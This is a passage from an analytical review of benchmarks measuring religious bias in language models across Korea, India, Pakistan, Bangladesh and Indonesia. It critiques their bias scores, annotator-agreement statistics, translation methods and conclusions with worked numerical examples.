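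(1 − 0.6) × (2 × 30/40 − 1) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no lean in either direction. *KoBBQ* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a Korean version of the test, uses a simpler formula that subtracts the number of answers against the stereotype from the number of stereotyped answers and divides by the number of questions. Here the formula gives (30 − 10)/100, again 0.2. The two formulas always agree if every answer is valid, because 1 − accuracy is then the share of answers that name a person.

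Models that behave very differently can have the same bias score. Out of 100 ambiguous questions, a model that answers "unknown" to 80 and gives the stereotyped answer to 20 scores 0.2. A model that never answers "unknown" also scores 0.2 if it follows the stereotype 60 times and goes against it 40 times. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. In Korean, GPT-4 scored 0.026 on ambiguous questions in 2023, but its accuracy was 96.5 per cent. It named a person in only 3.5 per cent of its answers, so it could not have scored above 0.035. When it named a person, it followed the stereotype about 87 per cent of the time.

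### Keep, modify, remove or write anew

Jin and colleagues also developed a procedure for adapting BBQ, which later researchers copied. They kept a template if its stereotype exists in South Korea, changing only details such as the name of a supermarket. They changed the group in a template if Koreans hold the stereotype about a different one. Drug use, for example, is a stereotype of poor people in BBQ but of rich people in Korea. They removed templates that don't fit Korean society, such as one about Americans and guns, and wrote new ones based on research, surveys and news reports.

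Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, adapted the test to India in eight languages, including Hindi, Bengali and English. Hashmat, Mirza and Raza (2025), in *PakBBQ*, did so for Pakistan in English and Urdu, and Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaBBQ*, for Bangladesh in English and Bengali. BBQ has 25 templates on religion, and the four teams treated them very differently:

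| Country | Researchers | Kept | Modified | Removed | New | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Jin and colleagues | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 20 |
| India | Tomar and colleagues | 15 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 28 |
| Pakistan | Hashmat and colleagues | 0 | 0 | all | 25 | 25 |
| Bangladesh | Gomes and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

(The Korean numbers for kept, modified and new templates leave out those that failed later checks.)

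India and Bangladesh share a border and a language, yet 17 of the 25 templates were kept for India and only five for Bangladesh. Gomes and colleagues removed most of the other 20 because they concerned groups that are rare in Bangladesh, such as Jews and Mormons, or reflected Western views of Muslims. Removing templates for reflecting Western views is sound, because a stereotype that a majority holds about a Muslim minority may mean little where nine in ten people are Muslim.

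A group's rarity in a society is a weaker reason to remove a template about it, because people can hold hostile beliefs about groups they have never met. None of the teams asked the public about the templates they removed. For KoBBQ, four Korean authors decided which templates to remove, then surveyed Koreans only about the rest. For BanglaBBQ, the researchers sorted the templates themselves.

Gomes and colleagues also removed an item that linked beards to poverty, because beards can be religious markers in Bangladesh. An answer about a bearded man could have reflected a belief about poverty, religion or both. But beards, like surnames, can be a proxy for religion, and could have been the basis of a new template about how models treat visibly devout Muslims.

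### Five religion templates in Bangladesh

Gomes and colleagues ran the adapted templates on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Religion had the highest bias of the six adapted categories in both models and both languages. The scores are for ambiguous questions and use the Korean formula:

| Model and language | Religion | Next highest category |
|---|---|---|
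| Qwen3-4B, English | 0.300 | 0.261 (disability) |
| Qwen3-4B, Bengali | 0.800 | 0.443 (socio-economic status) |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 0.300 | 0.202 (age) |
| Qwen3-8B, Bengali | 0.350 | 0.244 (physical appearance) |

A score of 0.8 is very high. It means at least 80 per cent of the answers followed the stereotype, even though the right answer was always "unknown".

With only five religion templates, though, one unusual template can change the ranking. If each counts equally, a template adds 0.2 to the score when the model always gives the stereotyped answer and nothing when it always answers "unknown". Religion's lead is smaller than 0.2 in three of the four rows. Gomes and colleagues also had annotators judge only the newly written templates, so the annotators didn't check whether Bangladeshis recognise the five stereotypes. The result is a reason to write more religion templates and test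 again, but it can't show that these models are more biased about religion than about disability or age.

### New templates and doubtful scores in Pakistan

Hashmat and colleagues instead wrote all 25 of their religion templates themselves, drawing on Pakistani social media, news comments, journalism and research. The new templates cover sects, Ahmadis and Hindus, which makes them much more relevant to Pakistan than questions about Mormons.

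Hashmat and colleagues tested six models in May 2025. GPT-4.1 was noticeably less accurate on religion in English, as were DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in Urdu. On ambiguous questions, religion was one of the categories in which answers most often went against the stereotype. The researchers suggest that the models' developers may be overcorrecting for bias.

Another result casts doubt on the scoring. When the text contained evidence, the Gemini models scored −1 in every category, which means that no answer naming a person followed the stereotype. In BBQ's design, half of the evidence confirms the stereotype, so a model with this score would get at least half of the questions with evidence wrong. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite answered 88 per cent of all the English questions correctly. If half of the questions contained evidence, it must have got at least 76 per cent of those right,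 even if it answered every ambiguous question correctly, so the two figures can't both be correct for a balanced test.

BanglaBBQ shows one way to get such a score. When Gomes and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only evidence that confirmed stereotypes, it scored 1.00 in English, and with only contradicting evidence it scored −1.00. Its accuracy was almost perfect both times. Scores from one-sided evidence therefore reflect reading comprehension, and measuring bias requires combining both kinds of evidence. The Pakistani evidence may have been one-sided, or the scoring program may have failed to recognise stereotyped answers. A fault in the scoring program could also have affected the ambiguous questions, so the finding that models lean against religious stereotypes in Pakistan needs rechecking.

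### India's larger set of religion items

Tomar and colleagues have the most material on religion, with 4,800 questions in each language. In 3,888 of them, personal names indicate the religion, as they do in much real South Asian text. A separate category combines religion with gender, including the stereotype that Muslim women are veiled and submissive.

They tested five families of open models, all now old, on both BBQ and the English version of their own question set. The table gives their religion results for prompts without example answers. The bias score is positive when a model names the stereotyped group more often than the other, whatever the question. The last two columns give the share of stereotyped answers when the evidence contradicted the stereotype.

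| Model | Bias score without evidence, BBQ | Bias score without evidence, India | Stereotyped answers against evidence, BBQ | Stereotyped answers against evidence, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 9% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 2% | 43% |
| Phi 3.5 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 13% | 34% |
| Bloomz | 0.19 | 0.01 | 15% | 50% |
| Sarvam | 0.00 | −0.31 | 34% | 19% |

The last column seems to show that four of the models still answer according to Indian religious stereotypes when the text contradicts them. Gemma 2's result is surprising because it made this mistake in at most 6 per cent of questions in each of the other twelve categories.

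Another score makes prejudice an unlikely explanation. Tomar and colleagues also compared the number of correct answers when the evidence confirmed the stereotype and when it contradicted it. For Gemma 2 on religion, the difference was 0. If the set has equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model was wrong about 43 per cent of the time even when the stereotyped answer was correct, whereas a prejudiced model should usually answer those questions correctly.

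Reversed questions would produce this pattern. One of the paper's sample templates tests the stereotype that South Indians prefer not to speak Hindi, but the question meant to pick out the person who fits the stereotype asks who gave a speech in Hindi. With such a template, the answer key would be wrong whether the evidence confirmed or contradicted the stereotype. This is only a possible explanation, because the sample concerns region, not religion. Still, someone should check the religion templates for the same fault before treating the 43 per cent as bias.

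For the ambiguous questions, Tomar and colleagues introduce a "stereotypical bias score", the share of all answers that are stereotyped. Because the score doesn't subtract answers that go against the stereotype, a model that picked among the three answers at random would score 0.33 and look more biased than the model in the worked example, which would score 0.30. Llama 3.1's score of 0.34 for religion is thus about what random guessing would give.

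### Who confirms that a stereotype is local?

For the Korean test, Jin and colleagues paid a survey company to put each question to 100 people, balanced by age and gender. For religion, respondents usually chose every group that Korean society associates with a given stereotype, or answered that no such stereotype exists. A group became a target if it received at least twice as many votes as an even split would give, and a comparison group if it received at most half as many. For example, with five religions and 100 votes, a target would need at least 40 votes and a comparison group at most 10. The researchers dropped a stereotype if more than half of the respondents said it didn't exist.

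This is the strongest validation of the four, but because it relies on a majority vote, it would work less well for insults known mainly to the people they target. A representative sample of 100 Bangladeshis would include about eight Hindus, and even if all eight knew such an insult, they would be too few to keep it in the test.

The South Asian teams relied on far fewer people. Tomar and colleagues gathered stereotypes from 241 responses to an open survey and from earlier datasets, then looked for news or research that confirmed them. Two annotators checked the new templates. Volunteer students judged the templates in Pakistan, and paid students judged those in Bangladesh. In Bangladesh, the same three people made all the English judgements that decided which templates to keep. The papers don't report the religion of either student group, although it matters who decides whether a stereotype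 of Ahmadis is common.

All three teams calculated how far their annotators agreed, though the Pakistani paper doesn't give the results. The usual statistics have the form

agreement score = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. The statistics differ in how they estimate Pₑ. Fleiss' kappa squares each answer's share and adds up the results. Gwet's AC1 multiplies each answer's share by one minus that share, adds up the results and divides by the number of possible answers minus one.

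The choice can matter enormously. For templates on mental health, Gomes and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.798 in English but a kappa of 0.021. Annotators had three options (the intended group, the other group and "can't tell") and chose the intended group 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the other two options received 5 per cent each and 82 per cent of pairs agreed:

| Statistic | Chance agreement | Score |
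|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.90² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815 | (0.82 − 0.815) / 0.185 = 0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (0.09 + 0.0475 + 0.0475) / 2 = 0.0925 | (0.82 − 0.0925) / 0.9075 = 0.80 |

Gomes and colleagues reasonably prefer AC1 to kappa, because kappa can suggest chance-level agreement even when annotators are nearly unanimous. The low kappa is still a useful warning, because when annotators choose the intended group almost every time, there is little evidence that they would have caught a bad template. They may also have worked out from the wording which group the researchers had in mind.

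In Pakistan, Hashmat and colleagues computed kappa for each template separately and treated values below 0.2 as unreliable. If they estimated chance agreement from that single template, the threshold is meaningless. They thank seven annotators by name. If seven people split six to one, observed agreement is 0.714 and chance agreement is 0.755. If they split four to three, the values are 0.429 and 0.510. Kappa is −0.17 in both cases, and if all seven agree, it is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

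They also asked annotators to rate each bias's relevance to Pakistan from 1 to 3. They dropped a template only if it had a low kappa and an average rating below 1.5, so a template that was rated relevant stayed even when annotators disagreed about which group it concerned.

The Bangladeshi team kept a template only if two of the three students picked the intended group and its average relevance was at least 1.5. The relevance rule was lenient and removed only two of 466 templates. Even so, the students' judgements seem to reflect a real difference between the templates, because all four models that Gomes and colleagues tested were more biased on the 372 that passed than on the 94 that failed. In English, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.475 on the templates that passed and 0.179 on those that failed. The two sets cover somewhat different topics, which may explain part of the gap. Neither set has a religion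 category.

### Translation, and the word for "unknown"

A bad translation can make a model look less biased. Jin and colleagues compared their carefully adapted Korean templates with a machine translation of BBQ. On the templates they had kept, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 80 per cent of questions with evidence in their version and 66 per cent in the machine translation. Its bias score on ambiguous questions was also lower in the machine translation, at 0.120 compared with 0.183, probably because its comprehension of the text was worse. GPT-4 showed the opposite on the modified templates, scoring 0.033 in the machine translation and 0.008 in their version, so a bad translation may not lower the bias score for every model.

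The South Asian versions all depend on machine translation. Hashmat and colleagues chose Google Translate after two other systems made serious mistakes, such as translating "dark-skinned" as the Urdu word for "darkness". They warn that translation may also have distorted the names of sects.

Tomar and colleagues translated each English item into an Indian language and then back into English. If the cosine similarity between the original and the back-translation was below 0.75, a person corrected the translation. Annotators who checked samples rated the translations highly. But one wrong word in a long passage may barely change the passage's vector, so a translation that confused two religious terms could pass the similarity check.

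How a single answer is translated can also affect every score. In a trial, Qwen3-4B almost never chose the literal Bengali word for "unknown", so Gomes and colleagues replaced it with "not enough information". They picked this phrase because the model chose it about as often as it chose "unknown" in English. On the adapted templates, the model still gave the correct "unknown" answer to 64 per cent of ambiguous questions in English and 32 per cent in Bengali.

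Over all six adapted categories, Qwen3-4B's bias score rose from 0.224 in English to 0.294 in Bengali. But dividing each score by 1 minus the accuracy shows that the stereotyped share of answers naming a person fell from about 81 to 72 per cent. The score rose because the model named a person more often in Bengali. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern. The same may be true of religion, but the accuracy figures for that category aren't available.

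Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. On the newly written Bangladeshi templates, GPT-4.1-mini's English score varied from 0.264 to 0.475 across three versions of the prompt. Hashmat and colleagues began every prompt with "You are a Pakistani person", which could lead a model to imitate local opinion instead of giving its usual answer. They didn't run the test without that sentence, so its effect is unknown. Scores from different countries' tests therefore can't be used to rank societies, or even models, by religious bias.

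### Religions without a well-known stereotype

Rules that require annotators to agree on a stereotype tend to exclude small communities. In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this exclusion in Indonesia with a benchmark that isn't adapted from BBQ. One part contains 544 sentence pairs in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar, each approved by at least three of five annotators. Only 25 pairs concern religion, and they are scored together with 24 pairs on politics.

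In these 49 pairs, Qwen3-8B preferred the stereotype 59.2 per cent of the time in Indonesian and 73.5 per cent in Makasar, a language of Sulawesi. Hanif and colleagues suggest that local languages may amplify religious and ideological stereotypes. But the older model mBERT, which is unlikely to have learned much Makasar, also reached 67.3 per cent. The method doesn't correct for how common a word is, so models may prefer some of the stereotyped sentences simply because they contain more probable words.

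The other part of the benchmark covers 29 religions, including local traditions such as Kaharingan and Sunda Wiwitan. Models must choose between a favourable and an unfavourable label for a group, such as "settled" and "homeless", in tasks that range from a plain choice to writing a story or computer code. This doesn't require an agreed stereotype for each religion, so the test can include small ones. The drawback is that models can't answer "unknown", as they can in BBQ, to avoid judging people by their religion. Every valid answer is a judgement, so only differences between religions can reveal bias.

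### Does removing foreign items leave religion untested?

In the test adapted for Bangladesh, religion accounts for 160 of the 15,328 questions in each language, or about 1 per cent, so even severe religious bias would hardly affect the overall average. Gomes and colleagues replaced American first names with Muslim and Hindu ones, giving both people in each pair names from the same religion. This keeps religion from distorting the results on age or gender, but it also means that questions in the other categories never compare a Hindu with a Muslim, so they can't make up for the small number of questions on religion.

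Some of the new templates relate indirectly to religion. The education category includes madrasa graduates, whom employers may reject and others may suspect of extremism. GPT-4.1-mini showed its highest bias in this category in both languages. The templates about madrasa graduates may capture prejudice against devout Muslims, but the category also covers other kinds of schooling, and it can't show how a model treats Hindus, Buddhists or Christians.

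Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that their religion items contain few stereotypes specific to Bangladesh. They were still right to remove the unsuitable ones, because a low score on questions about Mormons would have given false reassurance. But it would be a mistake to treat the short list that remains as a test of religious fairness. The team wrote 466 templates on other subjects, so a few dozen on religion would be a modest addition, provided that members of the minorities they describe help write and judge them.

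## Do recent language models show the same religious bias?

Models released in 2024 and 2025 still associate Indian religious groups with stereotypes, though less openly than older models did. Researchers now mostly measure what a model chooses or writes instead of how close its vectors are to each other, so it is hard to tell whether the bias is as strong as in the Hindi embeddings of 2021.

Religious bias was easy to see in older models. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) found that GPT-3 gave violent continuations to 66 per cent of prompts about Muslims. Adding positive adjectives to the prompt lowered this to 20 per cent at best, which was still higher than for other religious groups. Developers have since trained chat models to avoid offensive answers, so a test that only checks for insults may find nothing.

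### Choosing a culprit and writing a story

For *FairI Tales*, Nawale and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them from 2024, on scenarios about 12 Indian religious groups. In one task, the model reads two versions of an event that differ only in the group's name and is asked which is more plausible. The event fits a stereotype of one of the groups, such as a Christian professor demanding stricter dress codes. The researchers count declining, picking both versions or picking neither as a refusal, which they regard as the best answer.

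In another task, the model writes a report or story about two groups and two stereotyped behaviours, without being told which group did what. Llama 3.3 70B then judges whether the text links each group to its stereotype. It agreed with human judges on about 93 per cent of a sample. These are the results for religion, with the third column calculated from the first two:

| Model | Refused to choose | Chose the stereotyped group | Stereotyped share of actual choices | Stereotyped links in writing |
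|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 49.4% | 49% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.5% | 56.5% | 72% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.8% | 60.4% | 68% | 46.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 60.2% | 92% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 67.9% | 93% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 32.9% | 85% | 67.4% |

(The table leaves out Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its published choice rates for religion, region and tribe are identical to those of Llama 3.3 70B to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error.)

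The smallest model chose at random, presumably because it has learned few Indian stereotypes. GPT-4o chose the stereotyped group least often, but only because it usually refused to choose. When it chose, it followed the stereotype about 85 per cent of the time. It also refused 89.3 per cent of religious scenarios about plain misconduct, such as pickpocketing, so it seems to detect crude accusations more readily than stereotypes.

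Choosing the more plausible event doesn't always show prejudice. India has far more Hindus than Baha'is, so almost any event there is more likely to involve a Hindu. This difference in group size raises the score for stereotypes of large groups and lowers it for stereotypes of small ones.

Another weakness of the writing task is that, in three of the four examples that Nawale and colleagues print, the behaviours appear in the same order as the groups stereotypically associated with them. One prompt mentions a Hindu community and a Sunni community, then says that one group has organised elaborate rituals and another has planned events about power and dominance. A writer with no opinion about either religion could assign the behaviours in that order and produce both stereotypes. Reversing the order in half of the prompts would show how much it affects the results.

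Nawale and colleagues also conclude that models are particularly unlikely to refuse religious stereotypes, but their figures don't clearly support this. In the plausibility task, 8 of the 14 models refused religious stereotypes more often than caste stereotypes, and 4 refused them less often.

### Which religions come off worst?

To compare groups, Nawale and colleagues rank them by how often a model picks them in negative scenarios, and again for positive ones. They then calculate

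rank shift = rank in negative scenarios − rank in positive scenarios

A group that ranks 2nd for misconduct and 9th for good deeds scores 2 − 9 = −7, which indicates a bias against it. On average across the models, the larger religions and sects tended to have negative scores, while Buddhists, Jains and Sufis had positive ones. This differs from the Hindi embeddings, in which Hindus were closer to praise than Muslims were. Ranks don't show how large a bias is, since two groups that a model treats almost identically still get different ranks.

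Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, published scores that do give a size. They had GPT-4o-Mini choose between positive and negative scenarios and computed Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They attribute the test to IndiBias, but its format and its groups match those of Nawale and colleagues. The score is a group's rating in negative scenarios minus its rating in positive ones, so a positive number is unfavourable:

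| Group | Score | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shia | +28.9 | Bohra | −1.2 |
| Sunni | +23.3 | Christian | −5.0 |
| Jain | +16.8 | Sikh | −9.3 |
| Parsi | +16.5 | Sufi | −10.1 |
| Buddhist | +4.3 | Hindu | −13.0 |
| Baha'i | +4.1 | | |

The two main branches of Islam did worst and Hindus best, which fits the embedding results. But the differences are small. On the usual Elo scale, a 28.9-point lead means winning 54 per cent of the time. The results for Jains and Hindus are also the opposite of the averages in *FairI Tales*, even though those averages include GPT-4o-mini. Neither ranking of religions is reliable enough to use on its own.

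### Matching public opinion in Asia

The main part of the March 2026 study by Shankar and colleagues asks whether models give the same answers as the public. They used Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, including India and Sri Lanka. For each multiple-choice question, they took the probability that a model assigned to each answer and compared it with the share of people who gave that answer. Their main published score is

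representativeness = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W measures how far the model's probabilities would have to shift along the answer scale to match the survey. It is the sum of the differences between the model's running totals and the survey's.

Suppose a survey splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent over four answers, and a model gives them 70, 20, 8 and 2 per cent. The running totals differ by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.08, so W, their sum, is 0.58 and the score is 1 − 0.58/3, or 81 per cent. A model that gave each answer 25 per cent would score 83 per cent, so a score of around 90 would be only about 7 points better than uniform guessing in this example.

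GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2 on non-religious questions and 90.2 on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6 and 89.9. A more detailed breakdown weakens this contrast:

| Type of question | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| Other non-religious | 92.8 | 89.5 |
| Age, education, language and similar | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| Religion | 90.2 | 89.9 |

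The headline figures for non-religious questions are the same as those for government and politics, the category in which both models did best. Neither model scored lowest on religion. On two other measures of distance, GPT-4o-Mini did about equally well on religious and other questions, and Gemini was slightly closer to public opinion on religious ones. The evidence that models represent Asian opinion on religion especially badly is therefore fairly weak.

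Asking in a local language helped somewhat. For Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala lowered one distance measure from 0.47 to 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered another only from 0.49 to 0.47.

A model that closely matches public opinion can still be unfair, since a majority can share a prejudice. The test can show how well a model reflects what Indians or Sri Lankans think, but not whether it treats Hindus and Muslims equally.

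### Is bias stronger in Bengali than in English?

*Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, August 2026) compares English with Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It covers religion, caste, region, language, social class and combinations of these. Each item is a sentence with a gap that a model can fill with a stereotype or its opposite. For example, a Sikh's "_ nature regarding trivial matters" can be "quarrelsome" or "compromising".

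For six open models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and the much older GPT-2, Bhatnagar measured how unexpected each completion was to the model. This quantity, the loss L, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the completion's tokens. The bias score is

score = mean of max(0, L of the opposite − L of the stereotype)

The average scores were 1.46 in Bengali, 1.41 in Hindi, 1.40 in English, 1.39 in Marathi, 1.38 in Tamil and 1.30 in Hinglish. A loss difference of 1.46 means that the stereotype's tokens were, on average, about four times as probable as those of its opposite.

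The problem is the max, which turns every preference for the opposite into 0. Suppose the differences for four sentences are 2, −2, 1 and −1. They cancel out, so the model has no overall preference, but its score is (2 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. A model whose probabilities are erratic because it handles a language poorly will therefore look biased. This could explain the Bengali result, especially since GPT-2 was trained mainly on English. The Bengali translations are also the least certain, because the two reviewers who rated their quality had a kappa of only 0.36, compared with 0.98 for Hinglish.

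Bhatnagar concludes that the open models showed the least bias in English, and statistical tests found significantly lower scores in English than in each other language. Yet the average score is higher in English than in Marathi, Tamil or Hinglish. Rank-based tests can order languages differently than averages do, but a conclusion about which language is safest shouldn't depend on which of the two methods a reader picks. The highest and lowest averages differ by only 0.16.

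The published averages combine all six topics, so they can't show whether religious bias is stronger in Bengali. The calculations produced a separate file for each model, language and topic. Publishing the religion files without the maximum would answer the question directly.

### The encoders behind search

A sentence encoder turns a sentence or passage into one vector. Search engines, and chatbots that look up documents before answering, use encoders to find the passages closest to a user's question. If an encoder placed Islam close to violence, a search for "extremist attack" could rank a harmless article about a mosque above an equally harmless one about a temple.

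Bhatnagar tested four commercial encoders in the same six languages: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Cohere's embed-multilingual-v3.0, and Voyage-3.5 and Voyage-3-Large from the company Voyage. The score for each item is

cos(group, stereotype) − cos(group, opposite)

This time the associations were strongest in English, and they differed significantly from those in Bengali (p = 0.029). Bhatnagar attributes this to the large share of English in the training text. As with the Konkani tests, it may also be because the encoders handle English better.

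Although Bhatnagar calls this a WEAT, it has no second group for comparison. One item compares "Dalit" with "labourers" and "CEO". "Labourers" might be closer to the name of any community, Brahmins included, because it also names a group of people. Only a comparison between communities could separate prejudice from this effect. The 1,296 scores also come from 54 items per encoder and language, or about nine per topic, and religion again has no separate result. Researchers have therefore tested current encoders in South Asian languages with religion among the topics, but these scores don't establish a religious bias or rule one out. The study also didn't check which documents a search would return.

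G S, Govind S and colleagues (2025), in *IndiCASA*, instead use an encoder to measure bias in chat models. They first found that ordinary encoders hardly distinguish an Indian stereotype from its opposite. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder popular for search, the average cosine similarity between religion sentences on the same side (two stereotypes, or two sentences that oppose them) was only 0.0013 higher than between a stereotype and an opposing sentence. For caste, the difference was 0.0232. Opposing sentences share most of their words, so a search for praise of a religious community could easily return insults to it.

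To fix this, they trained the encoder on 2,575 English sentences, 422 of them about religion, so that stereotypes moved together and away from their opposites. Language models wrote many of the sentences, and language experts and social scientists checked them. The researchers then hid words in IndiBias sentences and had seven chat models fill them in. One such sentence, published by Sahoo and colleagues, tells of people blaming a fight on "the kids from Muslim community". The encoder classed each completed sentence by whether it lay closer to the stereotype or to its opposite. If p is the share classed as stereotypes, the bias score is

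200 × |p − 0.5|

which runs from 0 to 100. For religion, the seven models scored between 1.2 (Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 3.5) and 8.6 (Gemma 2 9B). These were among the lowest scores of any category, and the researchers suggest that developers around the world have worked harder on religion.

These scores are too low to rank the models. The published fractions suggest that most models completed about 80 religion sentences, and a model that chose by coin toss on that many sentences would score about 9 on average. The accompanying text also gives Gemma 3 1B a religion score of 12.3, but the results table gives 1.6.

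The low scores may also come from the encoder itself, because an encoder that is bad at recognising religious prejudice makes every model look fairer. Even after training, the encoder separated religion sentences worst of all. A classifier built on it scored 0.73 for religion and 0.91 for social class, where 1 is perfect. If a chat model writes stereotypes 70 per cent of the time and the encoder classes three quarters of the sentences correctly, the encoder will label 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 per cent of them as stereotypes, and the bias score will fall from 40 to 20.

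### Bias without an insult

A model can also treat one religion as the default. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Odisha. Half of the stories came from prompts that didn't ask about caste, and for these the researchers identified the religion from details such as temple rituals or a mosque. Hindus appeared significantly more often than their share of the population would predict in all four states and for all three events.

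Seth and colleagues then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. In three of the states, Hindus remained just as overrepresented. In Odisha, their share of the stories fell, but the new stories were mostly about "tribal" customs, often without naming a tribe, and the Muslim share rose little.

The researchers suspect a winner-take-all effect. If 80 per cent of the wedding stories in a corpus were Hindu, a model that copied the proportions would write 20 non-Hindu stories in every hundred, while a model that always chose the most likely option would write none. Adding Muslim stories to the corpus would then change little until they became the majority. This explanation is plausible, but safety or style training could also have narrowed the model's choices, and the experiment tested only the finished product. Even if none of the stories contains a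 hostile word, a Muslim user who asks for a wedding speech without mentioning religion may get one that assumes a Hindu ceremony.

Sometimes a model leaves out religion altogether. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, May 2026) tested 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. An answer counted as including religion if it mentioned a faith, a religious practice or a religious leader. On average, only 8.4 per cent of answers did.

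This figure overstates the gap between models and people. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions, asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect religion in the answers, and kept the 150 questions on which the models' answers differed most from those expectations. One is "How old is the universe?", where answering 13.8 billion years without mentioning scripture counts as an omission. The test also doesn't compare religions, so it can't be used to measure whether models suggest a priest more readily than an imam. Indians might expect religion in answers to different questions than Americans do, so applying these results to India would require surveying Indians.

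Language models can change their advice when they are told a user's religion. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok play financial advisers in 432 exchanges about shares, houses and life insurance. The adviser and client were each presented as Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion. The researchers classed only 12 to 18 per cent of the answers as free of religious bias.

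In 15 of the 16 possible pairings, however, the prompt gave at least one person's religion, which encouraged the models to use it. Some religious content may also be useful, since many Muslims avoid loans with interest. It is more worrying that clients with no stated religion often received advice framed by the adviser's faith. Khan and colleagues studied how the advice was worded, not what it recommended. A Hindu and a Muslim could have received the same investment plan worded differently, which would be much less harmful than one of them receiving a worse plan.

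### Does safety training remove the association?

Some tests mainly measure whether a model can identify the socially acceptable answer. Shankar and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences about religion from the American test set CrowS-Pairs and asked which was "more socially acceptable". GPT-4o-mini picked the less stereotyped sentence about 92 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about 68 per cent of the time, though many of its answers were unusable. Yet when Nawale and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini which of two events was more plausible, 72 per cent of its choices followed the religious stereotype. The comparison is rough because the first test used American stereotypes and the second used Indian ones, but a person who believed the stereotypes and knew the rules of polite speech could also give both sets of answers.

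*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar split in GPT-4, which appeared unbiased on three standard benchmarks but showed stereotyped associations in tests modelled on the Implicit Association Test. Given this result and GPT-4o's many refusals and stereotyped stories, safety training probably suppresses the open expression of some associations without removing them.

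None of these experiments compares the same model before and after safety training, so this isn't proof. Nawale and colleagues tested only safety-trained models. Developers have published both versions of several Llama and Gemma models, so researchers could run the Indian religion items on each pair. If the trained version refused more often but gave the stereotyped answer just as often when it did answer, the training would have changed mainly its willingness to answer. Researchers can also look inside the model. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) searches Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 for individual units connected with bias, including religious bias. It covers English, Chinese, Filipino and German, but no South Asian languages.

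Removing every religious association would be a poor goal, because a program that moderates comments in India has to detect when people use "missionary" against Christians. Evaluations should test whether a model uses such associations to recognise insults or to decide whom to blame, which can't be determined from a vector or a refusal rate alone.
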